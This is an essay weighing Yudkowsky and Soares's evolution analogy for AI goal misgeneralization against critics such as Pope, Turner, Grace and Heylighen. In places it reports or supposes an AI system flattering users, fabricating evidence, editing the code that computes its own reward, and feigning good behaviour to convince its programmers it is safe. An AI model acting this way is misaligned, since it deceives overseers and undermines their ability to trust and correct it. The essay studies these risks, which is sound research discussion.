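If organisms don't acquire natural selection's criterion as a goal, a trained network may not acquire its developers' criterion either. Yudkowsky's best-known early example is in *Magical Categories* (2008), which criticises a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. In 2001 Hibbard suggested training simple machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more intelligent machines as their reward. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognize expressions better than any human, so it wouldn't be fooled by a picture that people can see through.

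Yudkowsky's answer has two parts. The first is that labelled examples always fit more than one category. If an AI has seen smiles labelled "yes", and frowns, cats and boats labelled "no", then both "smiling people" and "anything shaped like a smile" fit every example. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures, and the number of ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles is 2 raised to that number. How the system generalizes determines which way of sorting it adopts.

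Language models have weakened this part of the answer. A current chatbot can explain why a molecular smiley face isn't a happy person, because it was trained on a great deal of text by people who know the difference.

The other part has held up better. Suppose the AI learns exactly what Hibbard means by a smile. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it is powerful enough, it can mass-produce human faces fixed in a permanent smile. Better recognition of smiles doesn't fix this, because Hibbard wanted happiness but asked for smiles. In 2004 he amended the plan so that people's expressions of agreement would correct the AI's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky thought the AI would then manufacture things that resembled programmers agreeing.

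### Ice cream and sucralose

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another AI researcher, published a book-length version of the argument, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson 2025) paraphrases their point as the claim that a mind's training is a poor guide to what it will want in other circumstances. Someone who knew only how humans evolved could hardly have foreseen their taste for ice cream and sucralose, or their use of contraception.

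Ice cream contains real calories, so a hungry forager would benefit from eating it. Sucralose separates sweetness from calories much more clearly, since it is about 600 times as sweet as sugar and supplies almost no energy. Contraception similarly separates sex from reproduction. People use both on purpose, so these are failures only by the standard of natural selection. In Yudkowsky and Soares's analogy, human developers take the place of natural selection, and an AI that found its own equivalent of sucralose would have no more reason to regret it than a dieter has.

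Ice cream is mainly an example of how hard such preferences are to predict. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who know that humans evolved to seek sugar, fat and salt, and who therefore expect them to love bear fat with honey and salt flakes. *And it was surprisingly good* reports that somebody made the dish in November 2025 and liked it. The aliens' guess was apparently better than Yudkowsky intended, though no supermarket chain sells the dish. A commenter on *I ate bear fat with honey and salt flakes* pointed out that predicting chocolate ice cream would require detailed knowledge of Earth's biology, probably more than anyone has about a future superintelligence. But the aliens have to predict from theory alone, while developers can run a system and see what it chooses.

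The argument can be made without the ice cream example. Training strengthens whatever makes an AI behave well during training, and different goals can produce the same good behaviour there. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, compares AI systems to squirrels, which hoard nuts on an urge, without planning for winter. Natural selection could produce that urge long before it could produce an animal that plans. The supplement adds that chatbots' training data fits "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful" equally well.

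A more capable system has more options. Soares said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that a small difference between what our ancestors pursued and what was good for them became large when technology made Oreos and Doritos possible.

Suppose a system can earn three smiles a day by solving people's problems or one by telling jokes. A system that pursues smiles and a system that pursues people's welfare will both solve problems, so training rewards them equally. If each then gained a factory that could produce a million smiling masks a day, only the smile-seeking system would have a use for it. A commenter on *Magical Categories* added that if this system could foresee the factory, three smiles a day would hardly matter to it, and it would behave well mainly to convince its programmers that it was safe.

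This argument assumes a system that tries to make superstimuli, as people do. A goose responds to a soccer ball but never sets out to make one. Searches have found images of static that a classifier labels as digits. These results show that networks over-respond to strange inputs, but not that they plan to get more of them.

### What reward does to a system

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope responds to the ice cream example by arguing that people come to want ice cream because they eat some and it activates their reward circuits. On this view, the desire comes from ordinary learning and isn't an unforeseeable result of evolution in a new environment. He concludes that developers who don't want an AI to develop a taste for something shouldn't reward it for consuming that thing in training.

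Natural selection couldn't do this. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes how little it controls. The animals of one generation take billions of learning steps in total, then die, and everything they learned is lost. Differences in how many offspring they left shift the balance of inherited traits slightly, and the next generation starts learning again. Natural selection can adjust the reward circuits, but it can't step in when a particular child first tastes ice cream. It also couldn't reward people for caring about their genetic fitness, because ancestral humans had no such concept, whereas human values appear throughout AI systems' training data.

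Pope's account explains the craving for a superstimulus better than the initial response to it. Newborn babies like sugar before they could have learned to, and chicks hatched in an incubator peck hard at a striped rod that has never fed them. The AI systems that preferred static to any natural picture had presumably never been rewarded for looking at static. So a response can extend to stimuli outside the natural range without any reward for them, though a lasting habit of seeking them out may still depend on reward.

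In practice, developers can decline to reward the equivalent of ice cream only if they recognize it at the time. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up ratings to its training signal in 2025 because they seemed useful. It did not notice the flattery these ratings helped produce until after it had released the model.

Both sides cite flattery by AI models. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* treats it as a basic drive that training created by accident, like the squirrel's urge. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a forum post that criticises the book, attributes it to the training objective, since developers want users to enjoy talking to the model. The second explanation is simpler where raters or users did reward flattery. In that case, the model learned what it was rewarded for, and developers could change what they reward. This explains less if the flattery goes beyond anything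 the raters liked.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, another AI researcher, disputes the common, related assumption that a system trained with rewards will want reward and will therefore seize control of whatever hands it out. He argues that reward is a tool that shapes the system. When an action earns reward, the training algorithm strengthens the computations that led to it. Those computations may be about helping a user or reaching the end of a maze, and they needn't refer to reward.

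If Turner is right, a chatbot trained on a reward model's scores won't necessarily look for the highest-scoring string, even if it could find it. This doesn't refute the argument from superstimuli, because Yudkowsky also denied, in a 2007 essay that Turner links to, that a trained system aims at the criterion it was trained on. A system that cares about smiles and not about reward is what Yudkowsky fears. He and Turner disagree about what the system will aim at instead of the criterion. Yudkowsky and Soares expect goals that a capable system will satisfy in ways people would hate, whereas Turner leaves room for a mixture of learned motives, some of them close to what the developers intended.

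In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, rejects the comparison with organisms altogether. He accepts that an animal's sense of taste substitutes for natural selection, since an animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids being poisoned. But he argues that animals have such preferences because they must keep themselves alive, while a language model has no such need and takes its goals from the user's prompt. He also argues that no physical computer could work through all the possibilities needed to maximize a realistic goal.

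Heylighen's account makes a drive for survival less likely to arise on its own, but it doesn't rule out a misplaced preference. He defines values as systematic preferences, and a chatbot that flatters people who never asked for flattery has such a preference. People invented ice cream after trying a tiny fraction of possible foods, so finding a superstimulus doesn't require an exhaustive search either.

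### Typical faces and the most face-like image

A common worry is that an AI's learned goal could leave out one of the many parts of human values, and that this could ruin the result. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, replied in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that faces have many parts too. A face without a nose would be horrible, but systems that learn from photographs produce ordinary faces, with noses. If learning captures faces that well, it may capture values well enough.

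Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein answered Grace later that year. An image generator draws samples that resemble its training pictures, whereas a system that pursues a goal looks for the option that scores highest. The image a network scores as most face-like may not look like a face to anyone. Grace's evidence therefore shows that a network can learn what is typical, but not that its scores stay accurate when a system searches for the highest one.

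Current language models are trained by both imitation and search. They first learn to imitate human text, which is the process Grace has in mind. Later training is a search for behavior that scores well on a reward model or on automatic checks, such as tests of computer code. When a user asks a question, the model samples an answer from the distribution this later training produced.

A standard result shows how the two combine when developers use the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. If *T* is the weight of the penalty, the best possible outcome under it gives each answer a new probability proportional to

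old probability × e^(score/T)

With a very large *T*, the model samples as it did before. As *T* approaches zero, it always gives the highest-scoring answer. Suppose ordinary faces all score 5, and a grotesque picture that scores 30 starts with a probability of one in a billion.

| Penalty weight *T* | How often the grotesque picture appears |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 time in 7 million |
| 2 | 1 time in 3,700 |
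| 1.2 | 53% |
| 1 | 99% |

Grace is right about this system when *T* is 2, and Jenner and Treutlein are right when it is 1. The change is abrupt, so ordinary results at one setting give little assurance that results will be ordinary at a slightly lower one. Some developers omit the penalty, as ByteDance did in DAPO, its 2025 recipe for training models to reason. Only other limits, such as the number of steps, then keep training well short of the theoretical extreme.

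Even image generators rarely just sample. Most use guidance, a method Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans described in 2022. At each step, the generator compares what it would draw with and without the user's request, and exaggerates the difference. A setting of 1 gives ordinary samples, and 1.5 increases the difference by half, much as Perrett's group did with attractive faces. Moderate guidance makes pictures look better to most people, but strong guidance makes colours garish.

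### Where the analogy holds

Natural selection needs many generations to respond to a new food, whereas developers can watch what a system does and retrain it. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering model within four days. Developers' ability to see and correct failures supports the critics, as long as the failures appear while the system is still weak enough to correct. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with systems that people can no longer switch off or retrain, and a quick repair to a chatbot is not evidence about such systems.

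Developers also choose the training data, while natural selection involved no such choice. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares developers to dog breeders, who decide what to select for. In about ten thousand years, dogs have evolved smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of stress hormones than wolves, and they respond strongly to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. Paul Christiano made a similar comparison in 2022 and suggested that careful breeding for friendliness could probably work well beyond the range of current human behaviour. With AI, a small amount of well-chosen data can help a great deal. For example, placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun levels made the agents' mistake much rarer.

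Developers who choose the training data may still choose badly, just as breeders did when they gave pugs flat, babyish faces that people find appealing but that leave many pugs struggling to breathe. Developers also can't include examples of inventions that nobody has thought of.

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to the book, adds that training can store far more detail than a genome can. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, while Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 language model, holds about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, over 1,000 times as much. Yudkowsky and Soares think the genome's small size helped to make people honest, because real friendliness takes fewer genes than a complete guide to when lying pays, whereas a network has room for that guide. The post on breeding treats the same capacity as an advantage, because a network also has room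 for complicated human concepts. Since capacity alone doesn't show which side is right, the choice of data still favours the critics, though less than the comparison with dogs suggests.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is stronger if the cue-follower can make its own cues. Geese can't make giant eggs and beetles can't make bottles, but people built an industry around ice cream. AI systems already write text and computer code, and a system that can design products or run laboratories could make things unlike any training example. The post on dog breeding unintentionally gives an example. It suggests that superintelligent dogs could replace humans with better owners, who would love them and play with them more than any human could. Those owners would be a superstimulus that the dogs had created themselves.

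Current chatbots mostly make things because a user asks for them. The strange outputs described so far came from researchers' searches or from training, not from a system seeking something to enjoy. This distinction will matter more as developers give systems longer tasks and more freedom.

People sometimes recognize a superstimulus and refuse it. They keep candy out of the house or set limits on their phones. Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 that he liked chocolate but would be glad to redesign it, or his own biochemistry, to make it less harmful. An AI system may be better than people at recognizing a superstimulus, since it can read what they have written about supernormal stimuli, including this argument.

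But people refuse candy for their health or their looks, and almost never for their genetic fitness. They use contraception for their own reasons too. An AI that refused a superstimulus would likewise be protecting other things it cared about, so its refusal would help humans only if it cared about human welfare. An AI may also recognize a superstimulus without refusing it. The prosecutor model in Wei's experiment learned to identify fabricated evidence almost perfectly and went on fabricating it. The post on breeding also distinguishes recognition from refusal, and gives as a better example models that notice a distressed user's irrational belief and gently question it. For now these examples favour neither side, because the prosecutor and the gentle chatbots each did roughly what their training had rewarded.

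### Predictions that could separate the two sides

*Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists possible successes for the comparison with evolution. One is that people who design inputs to fool neural networks usually beat the people who defend against them, as attackers often do in evolutionary arms races. But the critics never denied this, and a useful test of the analogy needs an outcome that only one side expects.

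| Test | Expected if Yudkowsky and Soares are right | Expected if the critics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Train matched models with and without reward for flattery | Removing the reward leaves some other misplaced goal, which appears in new situations | The flattery disappears and nothing similar replaces it |
| Offer a system a new way to get its cue without doing the task | More capable systems take it more often | Systems keep doing what training rewarded, whatever their capability |
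| Search for the answer that a reward model scores highest | The answer stays strange as models improve | The answer looks more and more like one a person would choose |
| Let a system work for a long time without a set task | It keeps returning to goals that nobody gave it | It has no consistent aim, or pursues recognizably human ones |

The last row mainly tests Heylighen's view. The other rows bear on the views of Pope, Turner and Grace, in that order, although a mixed result is likely in each case.

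*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues, provides some evidence on the second row. They trained a language model on a series of tasks with exploitable scoring, starting with flattery. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward, something it had never done in training. It did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, while a model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000. The result is evidence against the claim that systems only repeat actions that training has rewarded, but a rate of about one in 700 is far lower than we would expect from a system devoted to getting reward. Repeating the test on more capable models given the same training would show whether the rate rises.

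On the third row, an older result supports Grace. In 2019 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues trained an image classifier on pictures altered to mislead it, so that it would learn to resist such alterations. When they then searched for pictures that it would score highly as a particular kind of object, they got recognizable objects instead of static. So a search for extreme scores doesn't have to produce nonsense if training has included enough attempts to fool the network. The pictures were still imperfect, and the classifier had only a limited set of categories to learn. Human welfare is much harder to label, and a reward model's errors are harder to spot than errors in a picture. Researchers could run the same search on each new generation of reward models and ask people whether they would have chosen the highest-scoring answers.
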